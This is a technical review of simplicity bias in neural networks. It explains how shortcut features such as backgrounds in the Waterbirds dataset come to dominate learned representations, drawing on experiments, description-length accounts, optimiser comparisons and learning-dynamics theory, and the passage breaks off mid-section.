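# Simplicity bias and why shortcut directions dominate learned representations

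## Features, directions and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn and rely on properties of their input that are simple to compute. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. Many different rules can fit the same examples, and training usually settles on a simple one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, argue that this preference is a large part of why networks with far more weights than training examples work on new data. The preference is harmful when a simple rule fits the training examples but fails on other data. It may also distort what researchers find when they try to interpret a network's internal states.

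### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training images, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background therefore matches the bird type in 4,555 images, or 95%.

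A rule that uses only the background gets those 95% right and the other 240 images wrong. The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. The bird's body is the intended feature, which the designers want the model to use. (Many papers say "spurious" for shortcut and "core" for intended.) When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on these images, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it had learned about those 56 did not carry over to new ones.

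### From a feature to a direction

For each image, a layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. The next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produces about two thousand numbers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as the result $f(I)$ of applying some function $f$ to an input $I$. The background feature could be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. This definition doesn't depend on a network, so a given network may or may not compute the feature.

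If a network represents a feature, its activations change when the feature's value changes. The unit vector along which they change is the feature's direction. The direction of a two-valued feature, such as land or water, is easy to estimate by subtracting the average activations for land images from the average for water images and scaling the result to length one. Lampinen and colleagues found that such difference vectors affect the output of a small network. Adding or subtracting a multiple of one feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature, and changed its answer about the other feature only when the multiple was extremely large.

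Some papers use "feature" for the direction itself, or for the number obtained by projecting activations onto it. Separate terms for the property and its direction are useful because, in the interesting cases, the property is clearly present in the image but its direction is hard to find in the network.

How strongly does a layer represent a feature? One answer is the variance explained by the feature. Let $\phi(I)$ be the activations with their average subtracted. Fit a linear regression that predicts all the activations from the feature's value alone, and call its coefficients $W$. Then

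$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f(I) - \phi(I)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(I)\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance in the activations that the regression does not predict, and the denominator is their total variance. Lampinen and colleagues fit $W$ on one set of inputs and compute $R_f^2$ on another. The regression predicts the activations from the feature, whereas a classifier predicts the feature from the activations.

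Suppose a toy layer's activations are $3s\,u + 1c\,v$, where $s$ is the background ($\pm1$), $c$ is the bird ($\pm1$), and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If background and bird vary independently, the total variance is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, so the background explains 90% of it and the bird 10%. Yet the sign of the projection onto $v$ identifies the bird perfectly.

The calculation goes wrong if the two features are correlated. Suppose water and land are equally common, as are the two kinds of bird, but background and bird agree 95% of the time, a correlation of 0.9. The bird then largely predicts the background, so the variance explained by the bird rises from 10% to 83% with no change in the network. Measurements of this kind need inputs on which the features vary independently. Lampinen and colleagues construct their data that way. The Waterbirds test set comes close, because each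 kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes.

### Three ways of reading activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, in order of variance. In the toy layer, the top component is the background direction, so a plot of only that component would not show the bird direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction error, so leaving out a direction that carries little variance adds little to the penalty.

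A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict one feature. The training requires labels for that feature, so researchers can only use probes to find features they already thought to look for.

### What counts as simple

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) reviews the rival definitions of "simplicity bias" and concludes that there is no consensus. Five of these definitions recur in this literature.

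The most direct form of simplicity is linear availability, which means that a weighted sum of the inputs, or of some layer's activations, already gives the feature's value. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature was the value of a single input. A linear classifier could read it with at least 98% accuracy from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision rule needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature. If positive examples lie above a threshold and negative ones below it, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five stripes along an axis, the rule needs four. The count is exact on data designed for it, but nobody knows how to compute it for features such as a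 bird's beak or plumage.

A third definition uses frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measures this by applying a Fourier transform to the function that a network computes, on inputs with only two dimensions. Photographs have far too many dimensions for that, so *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) instead compares a model's sensitivity to the broad, smooth content of an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. This measure is related but different, because it is based on frequencies in the image rather than in the function.

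Description length is the most abstract definition of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues write down a function's output for every possible input as one string of bits (128 of them, for functions of seven binary inputs) and measure how well the string compresses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also account for mistakes. They propose that the preferred rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known. In the bird counts above, someone who knows only the backgrounds still needs about 1,170 bits to record the 4,795 labels. A perfect bird-based rule is therefore preferred only if describing it takes fewer than 1,170 bits more than describing the background rule. Twice as many images would double that limit, so on this theory more data favours the more complicated rule.

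Under the last definition, a feature is simpler the earlier a linear probe can read it in a trained network. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues extracted 10,000 directions from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and scored each by how much information about it a linear probe could get from each earlier layer, averaged over those layers. Detectors of sky and grass were simple, while detectors of whiskers and insect legs, which a probe could read only near the end of the network, were among the most complex.

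These measures can disagree, and parity is the standard example. A parity feature is 1 when an odd number of some chosen input bits are on, which takes one line to describe. But if the bits are random, any group that leaves out one of the chosen bits gives no information about the answer, so a weighted sum of the inputs is uncorrelated with it. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, make the general point for models of interacting groups: a very short rule can still need all of its variables jointly. As *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) points out, minimum description length also depends on which operations one takes as primitive, and parity is much longer to write with only AND, OR and NOT than with a built-in "sum modulo 2".

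Measures of simplicity can also give conflicting results on real models. Chang and colleagues smoothed the internal response functions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which should make it simpler. Their measure, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity, rose from 1.59 to 2.42 in one version of the model. An older measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout.

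How simple a feature is also depends on the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) describes a digit-classification task in which a white patch sits in the left corner of even digits and the right corner of odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network learns to rely on the patch's position and fails when the patch moves. A network that processes pieces of the image separately and ignores their order cannot distinguish left from right, so the patch doesn't harm its performance.

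Paren expects the measures to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. That seems right for birds and backgrounds, where the shortcut is mostly colour and texture spread over a large area, but the expectation has not been tested much.

### Predictivity and availability

Two easily confused properties make a network more likely to use a feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call them predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. If the sign of a feature $z$ is used to predict a label $y = \pm1$, its predictivity is $\Pr(y = \mathrm{sign}(z))$. For example, the background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, regardless of what it predicts.

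A feature's predictivity can be measured directly from the dataset, but its availability has no single formula. Hermann and colleagues vary availability in artificial data in two ways. They multiply a feature by a larger number before mixing it into the input, which changes only its size, or they pass it through layers of random nonlinear transformation, which makes it harder to compute and therefore less simple in the sense discussed above. In images, size can mean the number of pixels, and a background usually covers more pixels than a bird. So a feature can be highly available because it is simple or because it is big, and experiments on photographs rarely separate the two.

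This distinction provides a test for bias. If a network used features only according to their predictivity, it would rely on the bird whenever the bird predicted the label better than the background did. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds images respond to the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would.

### One label or several outputs

Whether a simple feature keeps a network from learning a complicated one depends on what the network is trained to output. Suppose it has a single output, waterbird or landbird. Once it uses the background, it classifies 95% of the training images correctly, and most of the error that could still train it to recognise birds comes from the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird. If background and bird matched in every training image, the labels would fit both features equally well. Shah and colleagues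 study this kind of task, in which several features can predict the same label.

When a network has separate outputs for the background and the bird, getting the background right does not reduce the error on the bird output, so training keeps adjusting the weights until the network computes both features. Lampinen and colleagues study this setting with statistically independent features. Their networks generally exceed 95% accuracy on every feature for new inputs, but the simple features still tend to account for more of the variance in the networks' representations.

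That result would make no sense if "weakly represented" meant "not learned". A feature is not learned if the network never computes it in a form that works on new inputs. It is weakly represented if the network computes it but its direction carries little variance, like the bird in the toy layer. There is also the case where a feature is present and the final layer gives it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always agreed. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. With the background replaced by plain grey, the same classifier reached 94%, so it could recognise the birds all along. (It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and may have brought some of that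 ability with it.)

*Freeze then Train* (2022) notes that retraining the last layer works less well when the intended feature makes up only a small proportion of what a network has learned, because retraining then has to amplify that feature more.

### The four-link claim

Put together, these ideas suggest a chain that runs from training to interpretation:

1. The network learns the simple feature first.
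2. Having learned it, the network is slower to learn the intended feature, or never learns it.
3. The simple feature takes up more of the variance in the activations.
4. Methods that decompose activations, such as PCA and SAEs, therefore find it more easily.

Each link is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes methods for removing shortcuts as relying on "tenuous assumptions", including that shortcuts are learned faster or have simpler representations.

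Large variance may be a cause of early learning as well as a result of it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examined handwritten digits coloured so that colour matched the label 90% of the time. The top two principal components of the raw images mostly captured colour. The paper concludes from its experiments that networks learn early whatever varies most in the data.

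The weakest part of the argument is probably the connection between a shortcut holding back the intended feature and the measurements of variance. The evidence for holding back comes from networks with one label to predict, whereas the cleanest measurements of variance come from networks that had a separate output for each feature and learned them all.

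## Which feature a network relies on when several predict the label

The clearest evidence of simplicity bias comes from how trained networks behave, rather than from the order in which they learn features. When several features predict the same label, ordinary test accuracy does not show which of them a network uses, because they all give the same answer. To find out, researchers have to build data in which they can change one feature without changing the others.

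### Randomising one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues built several datasets of this kind in 2020. In one of them, each input is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the two classes. The classes alternate in five stripes, called slabs, along each of the other 49. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers then rotated the data at random, so that no feature lined up with a single input of the network.

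One way to test whether a network relies on a feature is to replace the feature's value in each example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy on two equally common classes falls to 50% if the network uses only that feature, and stays the same if the network doesn't use it. The test can also use a ranking score, which is 1.0 when the network gives every positive example a higher output than every negative one, and 0.5 when the order is random.

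Randomising the threshold feature brought the ranking score down to 0.5, while randomising all 49 striped features at once left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 striped features available to it. In a smaller network, randomising the striped features also left the distribution of outputs essentially unchanged, even though they made up nearly all of the evidence for the label.

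The networks could learn the striped features. When Shah and colleagues removed the threshold feature and trained networks on the same number of examples, they reached 100% accuracy using the stripes alone.

Image classifiers also relied on the simpler of two features that predicted the label. Shah and colleagues joined images from two standard datasets, placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph of an object from CIFAR-10. In all 50,000 training images, a zero appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Given only the photographs, the image classifier GoogLeNet can distinguish these cars from these trucks with 95.4% accuracy. On the joined images, GoogLeNet and three other standard classifiers reached 100% accuracy, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks did not help on the paper's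 datasets, because all the networks relied on the same simple feature.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result. Their simplified data have one threshold feature, one feature with three stripes, and $d-2$ inputs of pure noise. After brief training, the weights of a network with one hidden layer are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large on the threshold feature as on the striped feature. The weights on the striped feature barely move from their random starting values.

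### Dependence on a few directions

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a much broader family of data. They assume that the features vary independently once the label is fixed, that a threshold on one feature separates the classes by a wide enough margin, and that no threshold on any other feature does. They consider an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, initialized so that its hidden units can adapt to the data. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the threshold feature, no matter how many other features could also classify the data perfectly.

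They also proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to name the features first. Let $P$ be the projection onto a small number of directions in the input, and $P_\perp$ the projection onto all the remaining ones. A network $f$ has low-dimensional dependence if, for typical pairs of inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1),$$

and if a separate network trained only on $P_\perp x$ still classifies well. The first condition means that the network's answer follows the few directions in $P$. The second means that the rest of the input was useful too.

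Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on Waterbirds, using the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained ResNet-50 produces for each image as input. The network reached 91.9% accuracy, and three directions accounted for nearly all of its answers. Accuracy was still 91.5% when they replaced everything outside those directions with values from another image, but it fell to 62.5% when they replaced the three directions instead, which is about chance level if three-quarters of the birds are landbirds. On the joined digits and photographs, one direction was enough for 94.2% accuracy, compared with 99.7% originally.

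These numbers alone are weak evidence of bias, because any linear classifier for two classes depends on just one direction of its input, even one that weights the bird and the background equally. The three directions could therefore be a mixture of both. The evidence for bias comes mostly from the second condition, which shows that the network left useful information unused. The dependence is also only approximate. Replacing the other directions on Waterbirds changed the network's outputs by about 25%, although it rarely changed the predicted class.

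### When the easier feature is less reliable

If all the features are perfect predictors, relying on the simplest one doesn't reduce accuracy until conditions change. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature less predictive by moving 10% of the examples into the gap between −0.1 and 0.1. The threshold feature doesn't predict the label there, so the best rule based on it is right 95% of the time. The other 49 features, now with seven stripes each, remained perfect predictors.

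Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Randomising the noisy feature brought all of them down to 50%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than could be reached using the noisy feature alone. Since the networks weren't using the stripes, they must have memorised many of the remaining examples. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

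A network can rely on a simple feature even when it is slightly less reliable than a harder one. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen tested how much less reliable it can be. Their inputs were 32 bits long. A weighted sum of the first 16 bits gave the easy feature, and the hard feature required an exclusive-or computation on the other 16. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50% (useless) to 100%.

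When the easy feature was a weak predictor, the network relied on the hard one, but it shifted toward the easy feature as that feature became more reliable. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied mainly on it, even though the hard feature was right 90% of the time. The network therefore seems to trade off ease against reliability rather than always favor the simplest feature. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and the trade-off may be quite different with more.

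Hermann and Lampinen also trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In some datasets two of these properties matched the label perfectly. Afterwards, linear probes could read colour from the networks much better than shape, and shape better than texture. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, shape was actually harder to read from some layers after training than before it, despite being a perfect predictor of the label. The order of colour, shape and texture was the same as in untrained networks. This suggests a cheap way to guess which feature a network will favour, which is to probe it before training. (Probes measure what a layer contains, though, and a network's answers need not depend on all of it.)

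### Bias compared with an optimal classifier

When two features are both noisy, the best possible classifier usually combines them, so using the less reliable one is not always a mistake. A network relies too much on the shortcut if it relies on it more than that classifier does. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues built artificial data for which they could calculate the right amount of reliance.

Each example starts as two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$. For an example with label $y = \pm1$, they follow a normal distribution with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. The mean determines the predictivity. To be right 90% of the time, the intended feature needs $\mu_c = 1.28$. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has $\mu_s = 1.04$. The optimal classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the two, with weights proportional to

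$$\mu_s - 0.6\mu_c = 0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_c - 0.6\mu_s = 0.66.$$

In this case it should give the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

The network does not receive $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. It receives 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$, which set each feature's size in the input, are its "amplification". The paper's name for the random nonlinear layers that make a feature harder to extract is "nesting".

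After training, they ask the network to classify 900 points on an even grid of $z_s$ and $z_c$ values. With its answers written as $\hat y_i = \pm1$, the reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

A network's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the intended feature, and 0 if it uses both equally. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

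Hermann and colleagues trained networks with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network plotted in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which is large but well short of total reliance.

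The bias also depended on the architecture. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, deeper networks had a larger bias. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than otherwise identical linear networks. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, which is consistent with the paper's theoretical analysis of very wide networks. Nesting also had the expected effect, in that networks favoured the feature that was easier to extract when both were equally amplified.

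The most useful experiment for interpreting results on photographs used images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape encoding one feature. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch. Its bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger, up to five times the area of the square. At four times the area, the bias persisted even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. A circle's colour is no simpler to read than a square's, so size alone can produce a shortcut.

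### How more data can change the choice

The amount of training data also matters. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the preferred rule is the one that minimises

$$J(N) = L + N h,$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule in bits, $N$ is the number of training labels, and $h$ is the average number of bits per label once the rule is known. A complicated rule with a lower $h$ takes over from a simple one when

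$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose three rules, with invented description lengths, can label handwritten digits. The first uses the digit's colour and is right 75% of the time. The second uses its shape and is right 90% of the time. The third reads a watermark that shows which of two collections the image came from, then applies that collection's link between colour and label. It is right 99% of the time, but only on those two collections. A rule that is right a fraction $a$ of the time leaves $-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits per label still to be encoded.

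| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 labels | Total for 3,000 labels | Total for 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.811 | **861** | 2,484 | 8,163 |
| Shape | 500 | 0.469 | 969 | **1,907** | 5,190 |
| Watermark and colour | 3,000 | 0.081 | 3,081 | 3,242 | **3,808** |

With fewer than about 265 labels, the shortest description uses no rule and lists the labels at one bit each, which corresponds to memorisation. The colour rule gives the shortest description from there to about 1,300 labels, the shape rule from about 1,300 to 6,400, and the watermark rule after that. Shape is the intended feature, so more data helps at first but later does harm, because it favours the watermark rule, a complicated shortcut that a preference for simplicity had excluded.

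Marty and colleagues tested both switches by training networks to say whether a digit from a larger version of MNIST was at least 5. In the first test, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape. In the second test, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. They also added 50 watermark patterns to each dataset, which a network would have to memorise before it could use them. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as networks came to rely on the watermarks instead. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

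That correlation is impressive but somewhat circular. The researchers estimated each rule's description length by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, then adding up its excess errors as the dataset grew. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment usefully shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one the network relies on when several are informative, but it doesn't establish that the networks are minimising a description length in any independent sense. The tests also used only small networks with two hidden layers.

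The account can explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments kept relying on the simple feature. If the simple and complicated features all predict the label perfectly, learning the complicated ones saves no bits per label, and no amount of data would make the network switch to them. In the noisy version, the simple feature is uninformative for 10% of examples, which are easy to recognise because they lie in the gap around zero. Only those labels still take one bit each to encode, so learning the stripes would save an average of 0.1 bits per label, compared with a full bit if the simple feature were absent. The networks could therefore need up to ten times as many examples to learn the stripes alongside the noisy feature as to learn them on their own, which would explain why they could learn them only when the simple feature was absent.

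### How the optimiser changes the choice

An optimiser turns the gradient, the direction of steepest change in the error, into an update of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, estimated on a small batch of examples. Adam, long the default choice, rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer method that has spread quickly because it trains faster, works on whole weight matrices. It breaks each update into independent directions and makes them all the same size. If the update is $G = USV^\top$, with the sizes on the diagonal of $S$, Muon uses approximately $UV^\top$.

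Earlier work suggested that SGD was the worst choice when there was a shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes an experiment on MNIST in which every zero had a small red patch in the corner and every one or two had a green patch. The researchers trained two-layer networks and then swapped the patch colours. The network trained with Adam got 86% of the test images right, and the one trained with SGD got 66.6%. The SGD network's predictions also matched a linear model's more often, on 95.5% of the images compared with 84% for the Adam network.

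Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that either ranking is possible. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so both the pixel and the digit's shape predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser and tested each one on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

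At the standard brightness, SGD did better than Muon. Its network relied on the digit alone for longer, and by the end of training it followed the digit more often than the pixel on the conflicting images, while Muon's network followed the pixel more often. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Muon also did better when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD in some of these tests.

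They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first, whereas Muon learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. SGD's bias helps when the pixel is dim, because the digit is then the stronger feature, but it favours the shortcut when the pixel is bright. The coloured patch in *The Rich and the Simple* may have been the stronger feature, like the bright pixel, although the two experiments also used different networks and tasks.

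The comparison across brightness levels makes SGD look better than it would in practice, because it uses the best accuracy on shortcut-free images at any point during training. Someone who didn't already know about the shortcut would have no such images, so they couldn't know when to stop training.

The result is also evidence against the idea that networks always rely on the simplest feature. A single pixel is about as simple as a feature can be, since a weighted sum can use it directly, yet networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit when the pixel was dim. MNIST digits are also fairly easy for a linear classifier, so the two features differed little in complexity, and their relative strength seems to have determined which one the networks used.

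### When reliance is nearly total

Networks rely almost entirely on a shortcut mainly when it leaves almost no error for another feature to remove and is much easier to extract than the intended feature. The striped data and the joined images meet both conditions. Relaxing the first condition can be enough to bring the intended feature back, as when Hermann and Lampinen made their easy feature a weak predictor, or when Marty and colleagues added enough data for the remaining errors to matter. When the shortcut is not much easier to extract, as in the pixel experiment, networks can divide their answers between two perfect predictors.

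Results on photographs mostly fall in between. The standard Waterbirds classifier was right more than half the time even on its worst combination of bird and background. In a version of the dataset where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or turned it grey. Each change improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds, even though the background predicted the label as well as before. Blurring the background or adding noise to it helped too. The effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when the researchers trained only its last layer. A claim that networks rely on backgrounds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the size of the objects and the quality of the backgrounds.

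A network that relies strongly on a shortcut may or may not have also learned the intended feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary data, probes could reliably decode the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite in their pixel experiment. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could decode both the digit and the pixel throughout training, even as the network's answers shifted from one to the other. The pixel feature had grown stronger without the digit feature fading.

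## Why simple features are learned first

A network can keep a feature that it no longer relies on, so we can't tell much from its final answers about what it learned first. To explain the order of learning, theorists track how the weights change during training. They can't solve the equations that describe these changes for most networks, so they usually either leave out the nonlinear units or assume the network is infinitely wide.

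### An exactly solvable network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but gradient descent behaves very differently when it trains two.

If the inputs are whitened, every input direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, so the network only has to learn how the inputs correlate with the outputs. A singular value decomposition splits those correlations into modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength $s$.

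Let $w_1$ be the weight from a mode's input direction to the hidden layer, and $w_2$ the weight from there to its output direction. If the modes start out using perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, they don't interact, and each one follows

$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s - w_1w_2),$$

where the time constant $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so two small weights both grow slowly. Suppose the two start out equal, or "balanced". Their product $a = w_1w_2$, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned, then follows

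$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

From a small starting value $a_0$, the product grows exponentially and then levels off at $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at $1.33\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at $3.45\tau$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one is at 1.4% of its final value, and when the strong mode is 95% learned, the weak one is still below 4%. The two stages are this clearly separated because the starting weights are small. With $a_0 = 0.1$, the weak mode would be at 25% of its final value when the strong one was half learned.

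This learning order depends on the network having two layers. A single weight matrix trained on the same data follows $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, so every mode is half learned after a time of $0.69\tau$, whatever its strength.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output properties. They generated the properties from a branching tree, so patterns on the same branch shared many of them. The predicted curves were close to those of simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, even though such weights don't satisfy the assumption about perpendicular directions. The predictions were also close to the curves of a network with nonlinear units, but the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task.

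This theory explains the order of learning when a network has several outputs. If the only output is waterbird or landbird, there is only one mode, and its input direction is a fixed mixture of everything that correlates with the label, so the network would learn the background and the bird together. To explain why it might learn the background first, a theory has to allow some input directions to vary more than others, which whitening rules out.

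### Learning speeds in very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) allows for such differences. It measures how much a training step on one input $x'$ changes the output on another input $x$:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. In an extremely wide network each weight barely moves, so the kernel stays as it was before training. If training minimises squared error from an initial output of zero, the error along each eigenvector $v_i$ of the kernel then shrinks independently:

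$$\langle v_i,\, y - f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y\rangle.$$

Here $y$ and $f$ list the labels and the network's outputs for all the training examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue.

An eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of values across the training examples, such as positive for every image with water and negative for every image with land. This pattern has a large eigenvalue if raising the output on one water image also raises it on thousands of others. Networks tend to learn patterns with large eigenvalues first, which is called spectral bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that the kernels of common architectures are strongly biased towards simple functions.

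Learning in this regime has no plateaus. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the network learns both from the start, but at different speeds. The error on the first pattern halves at $0.23/\eta$ and the error on the second at $0.69/\eta$. By the time the first error has halved, the second has fallen by 21%.

### Why a common combination gets a large eigenvalue

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this theory to data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples. They are spread around a mean $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. Its eigenfunctions, the equivalent of eigenvectors when there are infinitely many examples, are projections of the input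 onto directions $v$, with eigenvalues

$$\lambda_v = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + m_v, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \Big(\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top\Big)v = m_v v.$$

The first term is the same for every direction. The second is larger for directions that point towards the means of clusters that are large or far from the origin.

Suppose each bird image is $b\,u + c\,v$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The background $b$ and the bird $c$ are each $\pm1$ and agree 95% of the time, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The matching images have means $\pm(u+v)$, and the mismatched ones have means $\pm(u-v)$. The eigenvalues are $1.9 + \sigma^2$ along $u+v$ and $0.1 + \sigma^2$ along $u-v$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, these are 2 and 0.2, so the network learns the direction of the matching images ten times as fast as the direction of the mismatched ones.

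However, the direction $u+v$ contains both the bird and the background, so a large cluster of matching images speeds up the learning of both features and does not by itself make the network learn the shortcut first. The network learns the background faster than the bird if the background is also larger in the input. If it is three times as large as the bird, the leading direction becomes $0.96u + 0.29v$, which is mostly background.

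### Why the influence can outlast training

A feature that the network learns first need not dominate in the end, because the slower directions eventually catch up. Lim and colleagues therefore also worked out the final linear network. Its weight along each eigenvector is the average product of the label and the projection, divided by the eigenvalue. In the example with equally large features, this gives:

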